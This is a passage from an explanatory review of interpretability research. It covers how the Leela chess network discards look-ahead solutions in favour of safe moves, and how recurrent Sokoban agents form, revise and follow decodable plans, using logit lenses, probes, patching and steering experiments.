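A network could look ahead and still choose its move on other grounds. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which Leela ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They argue that Leela computes the solution to these puzzles and that learned preferences for safe play then override it. This explanation is right only if look-ahead put the winning move first and the preference for safe play displaced it.

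### Reading a move from a middle layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find out which move scores highest before the last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique for language models in 2020. (A logit is a score before the softmax turns it into a probability.) The researcher takes the activations after some layer, skips the remaining layers, and feeds them into the part of the network that computes the output. This can work because each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total instead of replacing it, so activations in the middle of the network have roughly the same format as those at the end.

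Leela needs an adapted version, because it rescales the running total itself after every addition. Each layer does this twice:

*h*′ = Norm(*αh* + attention(*h*)),

*h*<sub>next</sub> = Norm(*αh*′ + feedforward(*h*′)).

Here *h* is the running total for one square, and *α* is a constant of about 2.34. After attention, the feedforward step processes each square separately. Activations that skipped the later layers would also skip the rescaling, so the output stage would receive numbers in the wrong form. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the later layers but zero their attention and feedforward results, so that those layers only rescale. They also zero the constants that the normalisation steps add. Keeping these constants would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

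Another method, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. It would be a poor choice here, because its training penalises the differences between intermediate and final outputs that Sandmann and colleagues are looking for. Their own version is also limited, because the move that leads at layer 5 is the one Leela would play if all later layers contributed nothing, which never happens in normal use. It isn't necessarily a move that Leela has chosen.

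### Strength and preferences by layer

Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament in which the policy from each layer competed as a separate player and always chose its top move. The table shows some of the ratings and the probability of the winning move in two puzzles. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Winning move, solved puzzle | Winning move, forgotten puzzle |
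|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 0.1% | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 25.4% | 59.3% |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 39.1% | 60.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 28.0% | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Last layer | 2268 | 87.5% | 5.8% |

Playing strength rises quickly over the early layers, changes little from layer 6 to layer 10, and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points. By the usual formula, the full network should score about 97% against the version without that layer.

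The solved puzzle is nearly a mirror image of the knight sacrifice described earlier. Black gives up a knight on g3, White's pawn takes it, and Black's rook moves to h6 with checkmate. The sacrifice first becomes the leading move at layer 6, but at layers 9 and 10 it ranks below a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 the leading move, with 51.7%, is the rook move to h6, which gives mate only after the sacrifice. The lens may be decoding a representation of this future move as a candidate for the current turn. Alternatively, the rook move may just look good at this layer because it puts pressure on the white king's file.

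In the forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move has the highest probability at every layer from 0 to 13, then drops to 5.8%. The full network gives its highest probability, 37.0%, to moving the queen back to c8. According to Stockfish, every move except the capture leaves Black worse off by the equivalent of more than four pawns.

Leela's ranking of moves normally changes a lot between layers. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' ranking correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. The ratings show that most of these late changes are improvements. The process that makes the network much stronger overall therefore also makes it discard some correct solutions.

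### Which puzzles count as forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They searched the Lichess database with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, which select puzzles that are hard for a weak network. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when it reached that point in the solution, so that Leela could complete the solution once the first move was played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also have forgotten puzzles, so the phenomenon isn't unique to this network.

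In 87.3% of these puzzles, the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the winning line. The winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%.

The definition is broad because the correct move has to lead at only one layer. It still leads at layer 13 in just 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and in the rest it loses the lead before the last layer. The definition also includes near misses, such as a puzzle where a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends with 36.0% and a pawn move gets 36.1%.

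Many early "solutions" may simply be luck. If the early layers favour captures and checks in general, the correct move will often lead by chance, since it is nearly always a forcing move. The mate-in-two puzzle looks like an example at layer 0, where four different queen captures together have 98% of the probability and the winning one happens to have the most. The known mechanism for sending information back from the third move can't explain this early lead, because its main component, the attention head L12H12, is twelve layers later.

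The change at layer 12 is more suggestive. The winning capture rises from 60.3% to 88.3%, while its closest rival, a queen capture on h2, falls from 23.3% to 3.3%. A general preference for captures would not explain this difference. Layer 12 contains L12H12, so the rise may well come from look-ahead, but a single example can't establish that.

### Look-ahead when the final move is wrong

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. When they patched in activations from a corrupted board, the target squares of the first and third moves again mattered much more than other squares. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches on random squares did. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this standard.

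The patching effects are smaller in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. In forgotten puzzles, the correct move already has a low probability, so Sandmann and colleagues accepted any corrupted board that lowered the move's log odds by at least 1.0. In solved puzzles, the corruption had to bring the move's probability below 10%, which for a move that starts at 50% means lowering its log odds by at least 2.2. Weaker corruptions would produce smaller patching effects even if the mechanism were equally active in both sets.

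Removing the attention weight in head L12H12 between the squares of the third and first moves lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6%, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mate-in-two puzzle, removing it reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still seems to support the capture in the final output, but other influences outweigh it.

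Probes recovered the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the puzzles and not from a weaker representation in Leela. The probes also had far fewer forgotten puzzles to learn from.

These tests show that the later squares still matter, but not that look-ahead put the correct move on top in an earlier layer. To test this directly, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, removed the weight in L12H12, and read the policy at layer 13 again. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed all the other weights in the head. When they also removed the corresponding weight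 in L13H3, one of the additional heads that Cruz identified, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

This is the best evidence that some forgotten solutions depend on look-ahead and are not just aggressive guesses, but it covers a limited share of them. There were 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move led at layer 13, and removing both weights eliminated that lead in 32.2% of them. That is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the whole forgotten set, and the control suggests that some of these would have changed anyway. Sandmann and colleagues rightly call such rates lower bounds, because the information can reach the first move's square by other paths. Still, nobody has shown that look-ahead produced the early lead in most forgotten puzzles. The objection that a multi-move pattern could depend on the same squares applies here as much as to the original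 experiments.

### Whether the network detects the win

If Leela had found a forced win, it should estimate a high chance of winning. Its estimate averages 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones, and is only 1.4% in the mate-in-two puzzle. After the winning move is played, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%, so Leela usually rates the position as good after the first move but not before it.

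Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates by comparing them with the policy. If *π*(*m*) is the probability of move *m* and *W*(*m*) is the estimated chance of winning after it, the expected chance of winning is

*Ŵ* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *π*(*m*) *W*(*m*).

This comes to 23.0% on average, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a 75.7% chance of winning. The two outputs are therefore consistent, and the estimate is low because Leela will probably play something else.

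This shows that the outputs are consistent, but it doesn't make the low estimate correct. Leela learned to predict the results of games the engine played with search, which would nearly always choose the winning move in these positions, so an accurate estimate would be much higher. Both outputs miss the win, which counts against the claim that Leela solves the puzzle internally. But both are computed from the activations after the last layer, so the network could have detected the win at layer 12 and lost it by the end. Applying the lens to the estimate of winning as well as the moves would help decide between these possibilities.

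### The shift towards safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8, a version of the engine from 2016. It evaluates positions with formulas written by people, with separate scores for such things as king safety and threats. More recent versions use a neural network that has no such readable parts. For each score *c* and each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves change that score on average:

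Δ*c<sub>ℓ</sub>* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *π<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*m*) [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(present position)].

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that lowers it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. The measure depends only on the probabilities the layer gives to moves, so it doesn't require the network to represent king safety itself.

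In the 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted steadily towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This shift matches the pattern in the forgotten puzzles, where a quiet move usually replaces a forcing one, but it doesn't show that the final policy is cautious overall. Many of Stockfish's scores are zero in many positions, which distorts the averages, so only the trend in each score across the layers is informative.

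### Steering against caution

A shift towards safe play could accompany the loss of the solutions without causing it. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether it was a cause by steering the network. For each of Stockfish's scores, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations at a given layer would most increase the full network's preference for that score. They averaged this direction over all squares in 10,000 ordinary game positions to get one list of 768 numbers, then added a multiple of that list to the activations on every square.

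The most effective setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13. The added vector was large, at half the size of the layer's average activation vector. This setting raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid choosing a setting that worked by luck, Sandmann and colleagues picked the strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. With the strength that worked best across all the puzzles, Leela solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

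They then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose it. After they removed 53 puzzles that were also in the general set, steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. Random vectors had much less effect in the general set, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

Steering at layer 2 to increase the network's preference for exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. A better solution in the middle layers would have raised the probability earlier, so this supports the claim that the steering vector weakens whatever normally pushes the correct move down.

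The vector also does more than restore discarded solutions. In the general set, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that for about 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles, the lens had not shown the solution as the top move at any layer.

A general preference for forcing moves would explain some of this, because puzzle solutions often use such moves. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each of Stockfish's scores distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Scores that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related scores steered better than this relationship predicted, and the score for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most. A preference for forcing moves alone would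 also often pick the wrong one, as with the four queen captures in the mate-in-two puzzle, so the steered network still needs some information about which forcing move works.

### What the training target asks for

When Leela discards these sacrifices, it departs from the search it learned to imitate, which almost always favors them. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

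So the training target would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training, which they probably never did. Measured by Leela's training loss, the policy at layer 13 was closer to the target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer evidently makes adjustments that usually help but carry over badly to these positions.

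In normal use, the engine's search corrects most of these mistakes. It found the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048. When it used the policy from layer 13 instead of the final one, it needed less search and solved 75.3% with a budget of eight.

### What steering cannot identify

The experiments are good evidence that reducing Leela's caution recovers many of the lost solutions, but they don't show which components produce that caution or how. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Stockfish's scores stand in for whatever Leela represents. A vector added to all 64 squares can change many calculations at once, so its success doesn't show which of them normally discards the sacrifice.

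The results fit a simple sum at least as well as an "override", which suggests that a separate part of the network vetoes a finished solution. In a sum, look-ahead adds something to the sacrifice's score, but other considerations add more to the score of a quiet move. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, and a short look-ahead calculation can miss a defence, so a network that gave such calculations limited weight would play well on the whole but fail some puzzles it had partly worked out.

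Testing the vector on positions where the sacrifice fails would help show what it does. The patching experiments already supply many such positions, since each corrupted board slightly changes a puzzle so that the winning move becomes worse. If steering only removes unjustified caution, Leela should still reject the sacrifice on those boards, but if it makes Leela more aggressive in general, Leela should start playing sacrifices that lose.

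## Plans: what the Sokoban network represents about its future moves

In Leela, the signs of look-ahead concern a few later squares in a line of play. In networks that play the puzzle Sokoban, researchers can decode something closer to a complete route, with the direction in which a box will leave each square along the way. They can also make the agent follow a different route by writing that route into the network. This makes Sokoban the strongest case that a network trained only by reward has plans, though it is less clear that the network evaluates them.

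### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so they have to stand to the left of a box to move it right, and a box in a corner is stuck there.

Many mistakes are less obvious than pushing a box into a corner. Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The usual reward scheme still encourages this move. In one common version, the agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, and gets 10 for finishing the level. An agent that always takes the nearest point will miss the 10 points for finishing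 in some levels.

Sokoban is also hard for computers because it is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every level quickly. The neural network studies use small, randomly generated levels with four boxes and four targets. There are 900,000 training levels of ordinary difficulty, and harder sets of levels that earlier agents failed to solve in ten attempts. The agent hasn't seen the test levels before, so it can't rely on memorised solutions.

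### A network laid out like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the architecture of these networks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory called the cell state. At each update, it computes new content *u* and two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, which control how much old memory it keeps and how much new content it adds:

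*c*<sub>new</sub> = *f* × *c*<sub>old</sub> + *i* × *u*.

In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid, and convolutions compute the gates and the new content. The DRC's grid has the same layout as the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. Researchers can look at the corresponding place in the memory to find out what the network stores about a square.

The version that most studies use has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is a tick. If *s* stands for the memory of all three layers, *x* for the encoded board and *F* for one pass through the stack, then a game step computes

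*s<sub>t</sub>* = *F*(*F*(*F*(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x<sub>t</sub>*), *x<sub>t</sub>*), *x<sub>t</sub>*).

The three layers have different weights, but each layer uses the same weights at every tick. With three ticks per move, the network performs nine layers of computation, and its memory carries the results over to the next move.

Each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so details have to spread across the board step by step. A separate connection gives every square a summary of the whole board. After the last tick, a network without a grid layout turns the result into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. This design makes it easy to learn a local rule and apply it repeatedly at every square, which matters for interpreting almost everything below.

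### Behaviour that resembles planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They were reluctant to define it in a way that excludes a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute.

The DRC did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with an explicit learned model of its environment, solved 84%. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the DRC rivals MuZero in Sokoban.

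When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, the DRC's success rate on new levels was 6.5 percentage points below its rate on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The DRC trained on levels with four boxes also handled levels with seven, with a 3.5% loss in performance.

Guez and colleagues gave the network more time by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept updating its memory. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An LSTM without the grid layout showed no such improvement. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

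A network that repeats heuristics could behave the same way. If it applies one local rule at every square, as dead-end filling does, it gets dozens of training examples from each board and can learn from few levels. The rule works just as well with more boxes. Its results take several rounds to spread across the board, so extra ticks help.

Extra time before the first move could help even a purely heuristic agent. The network has no useful memory at the start of a level. If it needs several ticks to compute its usual features, its first moves will depend on unfinished ones, whether or not they are used for planning. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to examine what the network computes while it waits.

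### One arrow for each square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC for 250 million steps on 8×8 boards. The network receives seven numbers encoding the contents of each square, rather than an image of the board.

They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of future events square by square, and tested for two pieces of information:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never";
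- the direction in which a box will next leave the square, or "never".

The researchers labelled each square after each episode and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers at the square in question. With five possible labels, it has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, which gives it little capacity to solve Sokoban by itself. A larger probe also uses the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 parameters. The baseline probes have the same form but take the raw board as input.

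Plain accuracy would be misleading here, since "never" is correct for most squares. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a probe's "left" answers that are correct, for example) with recall *R* (the share of true "left" squares that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The table gives the average over the five answers, so that rare directions count as much as "never". A perfect probe would score 1.

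| What the probe predicts | Squares it sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's entry direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's entry direction | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's exit direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's exit direction | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Including neighbouring squares in the input improves the baseline probes a great deal but improves the probes on the network's memory only a little. The network evidently stores most of the information about a square at the corresponding position in its grid, and all three layers contain this information.

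The baseline is easier to beat than it looks, because a probe given one square of the raw board has no information about where the targets are, whereas the network's memory at that square already reflects information from elsewhere. The gap shows that the network has combined this information into a forecast, but as with the agent that hugs the left wall, a forecast alone doesn't show planning.

When the forecasts are drawn together as arrows on the board, they tend to form connected paths, and the box arrows usually link particular boxes to particular targets. Early in an episode, the arrows often describe a solution to the whole level. They also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route, but most of these disappear later. The box arrows are more reliable than the arrows for the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes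 first and then adds the moves the agent needs to push the boxes along them.

### A route that changes

On one of their boards, the decoded route for a box changes before the agent has done much. The box is in the upper left and has to reach a target near the middle, and the shortest route goes down through a narrow corridor. At the first tick, the decoded arrows follow that route.

This route can't work because the agent would have to push the box right at the bottom of the corridor, but the box would block the way to its left side. The agent would also lose access to another box and target in the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear, and new ones lead the box to the same target along a longer route. All this happens within the first two steps of the episode.

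Bush and colleagues describe the agent as evaluating the short route and realising that it is infeasible. The arrows show only that one route replaced another. The network may have traced the short route forward to the point where it fails, or it may have a rule that removes an arrow when the agent can't reach the square it would have to push from. If it applied such a rule repeatedly, the effects would spread along the corridor much as they do in dead-end filling.

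On other boards, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target. In one example, that target is the only one the upper-left box can reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows lead the other box to a different target, which leaves the upper-left box with a workable route.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and stayed on the old route in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop revising them.

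### More ticks, better forecasts

Bush and colleagues designed the boards in these examples to make the arrows easy to read, so the examples can't show how often routes change in this way. Two measurements on larger sets of levels are more informative about the process.

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks of computation. The probes' scores rose over these ticks in all three layers. Since the board stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

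The other measurement uses the trap described earlier, in which a box next to the agent can block a corridor. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor's length and recorded how many extra steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for a corridor of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14.

The decoded arrows suggest why. A path for the agent grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, so it takes more ticks to cross a longer one. When the path reaches the entrance, the forecast for the nearby box changes from "onto the target" to "out of the way". This is good evidence that the network builds its route step by step, and it is hard to explain if extra time only helps the network settle after the start. It doesn't show whether the network compares routes, because a signal spreading along a single path would also take longer in a longer corridor.

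### Writing a route into the network

To test whether the arrows influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels, each with a short route and a long one. In one set the agent chooses between two paths to the boxes, and in the other it chooses between two routes for pushing a box to its target. Without interference, it takes the short route.

They then steered the network with the probes' weight vectors, using random vectors as a control. Along the short route, they added the vector for "never" at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had set off that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

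| Route edited | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From the trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From the trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary a lot between vectors. This is probably because half of the intervention is spoiling the short route, which many kinds of disturbance could do. The trained vectors still do much better, especially in layer 3. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, the success rate fell, more for the agent's path than for the box's.

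The edit specifies only the beginning of the long route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network extends the route by itself. The probes recover a continuation a few steps later, and the agent follows it to the end. This goes further than steering the mouse in the maze, where the edit changed only the mouse's destination.

To find out when in training the arrows appear, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more accurate arrows also gained more from five extra steps on medium-difficulty levels. The gain was reliable only once the arrows in the last layer were well formed, and it was larger in copies whose arrows improved more while the agent stood still.

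This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plans. It is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training. A poorly trained agent also moves erratically, which makes its future moves harder for any probe to predict.

### Forecasts fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained network with the same architecture. It receives a 10×10 colour image with one pixel per square. The outer squares are always walls, so the playable area is again 8×8. It trained for about 2 billion steps, eight times as many as the network of Bush and colleagues.

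The probes read all three layers at once and were trained on the hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each episode. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The long range is impressive, but some of these predictions may be easy, because a box with only one workable route to a target has a predictable path no matter how late the agent moves it.

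Another of their networks is convolutional and has no memory, so it has to compute everything afresh at each step. A probe on this network reached an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 80% accuracy. Accurate long-range forecasts therefore don't require a plan that the network carries from one move to the next. This network's forecasts improve from layer to layer but not over successive moves. The DRC's forecasts get longer and more accurate as it receives more steps.

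Taufeeque and colleagues also used a more careful way of editing activations. If *p* is the probe's weight vector for a direction and *h* the activations, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score *h* · *p* to a chosen value *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*/‖*p*‖²) × max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*).

The researchers set the scores for the other directions to zero. If the score is already above *α*, the formula leaves the activations unchanged, whereas adding a fixed vector can push them much further than necessary. They tested this method on 24,000 data points from difficult levels.

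Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time. The edits often failed when the new direction would obviously have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it needed to move away from. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously leaving the box stuck. This success rate was 82.5%, though making three attempts increases the chance of success.

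Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the other network, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues used levels with two ready-made paths and suppressed one of them throughout, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares in ordinary difficult levels. In a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also steer the agent by editing its own direction. They conclude that the network prioritizes box directions and uses the agent's directions as a secondary guide. This fits with Bush and colleagues' network, where the box arrows were more reliable.

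When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing the network's planned route, the network usually replaced a poor route with a better one. It seems to keep correcting its plan based on the current board.

### Pacing

Extra time helps mostly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with six extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one level, it moved a box aside, then blocked the way for a third box while bringing a second to its target. With the extra steps, it placed the second box first and solved the level.

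The trained agent also sometimes gains time by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They found 13,702 such cycles in the medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

Several experiments link pacing to the need for computation. Six forced steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In these cases, the agent needed only the time that walking the cycle took.

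They also retrained the network with an option to stand still. As they lowered the penalty for standing still below the penalty for moving, the agent replaced more of its pacing with standing still, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. If the pacing were accidental, we would not expect standing still to replace it in this way. The success rate fell from 70% to 60%, which they describe as similar performance.

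The decoded plans are consistent with this account. In hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times outside cycles. The score improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The comparison matches steps by time but not by plan quality, so part of the difference in improvement may be because worse plans have more room to improve.

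Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate. Training evidently rewarded it, but the network need not represent a decision to wait. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent could simply be moving around without pushing because nothing in the network strongly favours a push before the box routes are ready. Training would preserve this habit because early pushes can ruin a level.

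### Larger levels

If the network has learned a general procedure for building routes, the procedure should also work on larger boards. The original DRC can't accept them because its final part takes a fixed number of inputs, although its convolutional layers can process a grid of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final part with simple probes that read the next action at each square, then combined the probes' outputs into one move.

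The convolutional layers were not retrained. On a collection of levels made for human players, the modified network solved 221 of 486 that fit within 10×10, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. The largest levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels. One of the larger levels required 128 extra thinking steps.

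This is good evidence that the network does not rely on memorised routes for boards of a particular size. The low success rates are harder to interpret, because larger levels are often more difficult and the new output stage is cruder than the original.

A simpler test uses zig-zag levels, in which the agent pushes boxes through a long series of lanes. These levels require many moves but few choices. The network solved all of them up to 15×15 and none that were 16×16 or larger, no matter how much time it had. The learned procedure apparently has a limit on how long a route it can build or maintain, since a procedure that could extend a route indefinitely would solve the larger levels given enough ticks.

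### Does the network evaluate its plans?

There is strong evidence that both networks meet two of the three conditions for planning, in that they form plans and these plans influence what they do. The decoded routes cover many future moves, improve while the board stays the same, and redirect the agent when researchers edit them. The third condition, that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, is much harder to settle.

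Much of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from boards like the one with the blocked corridor, where it replaces a bad route with a good one. Bush and colleagues present their evidence of plan formation as qualitative, and they don't report how often the network drops or keeps an infeasible route. The rising F1 scores can't show this, because they measure how well the arrows match what the agent later does and would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan.

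Bush and colleagues collected 200 levels in which the agent always mistakenly blocks a corridor unless it gets extra time. They edited the network's representation of the corridor's entrance to indicate only that the agent would later step onto that square, and changed nothing about the box beside it. When they did this in layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

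So the plan for the box depends on whether the agent will need the square that the box would occupy. This causally links a future event to the choice of a present move, and it concerns the consequence that matters in these levels. Writing in the box's new direction instead worked well in layer 3, but in layer 2 it worked no better than random vectors. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. A simple rule against leaving boxes on squares that the agent will need could produce the same result. If "predicting consequences" is read broadly, applying such a rule to a represented future path is a form of evaluation.

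There is much less evidence that the network scores complete plans and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, but found no separate values for competing routes. Their probes recovered the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. The researchers saw the network abandon one route for another, but found no sign that it held both at once and compared them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

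The network's thinking time supports the same conclusion. Levels that it solved only after more thinking tended to have longer solutions, but thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the network searched through alternatives, it should take longer on levels with more of them. However, a network with better heuristics than A* could still be searching, but need more time on different levels than A* does.

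The two conditions about forming and following plans are largely met in difficult levels, but the repair of bad plans is unreliable. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target until time ran out. The other network resolved this kind of conflict within a few ticks.

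## How the Sokoban network builds its plans

Probes can show which route the Sokoban network's activations represent at each tick, but not why one route replaces another. That depends on the weights, which turn the activations at one tick into those at the next. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of this process for the network that paces in circles when it needs more time. A revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

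On this account, the network marks short pieces of route at the boxes and targets, then lengthens them one square at a time. It weakens pieces that run into walls, and competing directions on the same square suppress each other. Each operation mostly involves a square and its neighbours. The main dispute is whether repeating these operations across the board counts as search.

### One channel for each direction

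The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and found 20 that represent future box movements. For example, a high value at a square in a box-right channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Another ten do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels".

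The network stores a route as a trail of neighbouring squares rather than a list of moves. Each square has a high value in the channel for the direction that leads to the next. If a box has to go down two squares and then right, the box-down channel is active on the box's starting square and the one below it, and the box-right channel is active on the square where the box turns.

Many of the real channels shift the whole pattern by a square or two, and some mark a direction with strongly negative values instead of positive ones. To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from five facts about the current board and twelve about future movements. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, compared with 0.21 when they used only the facts about the current board.

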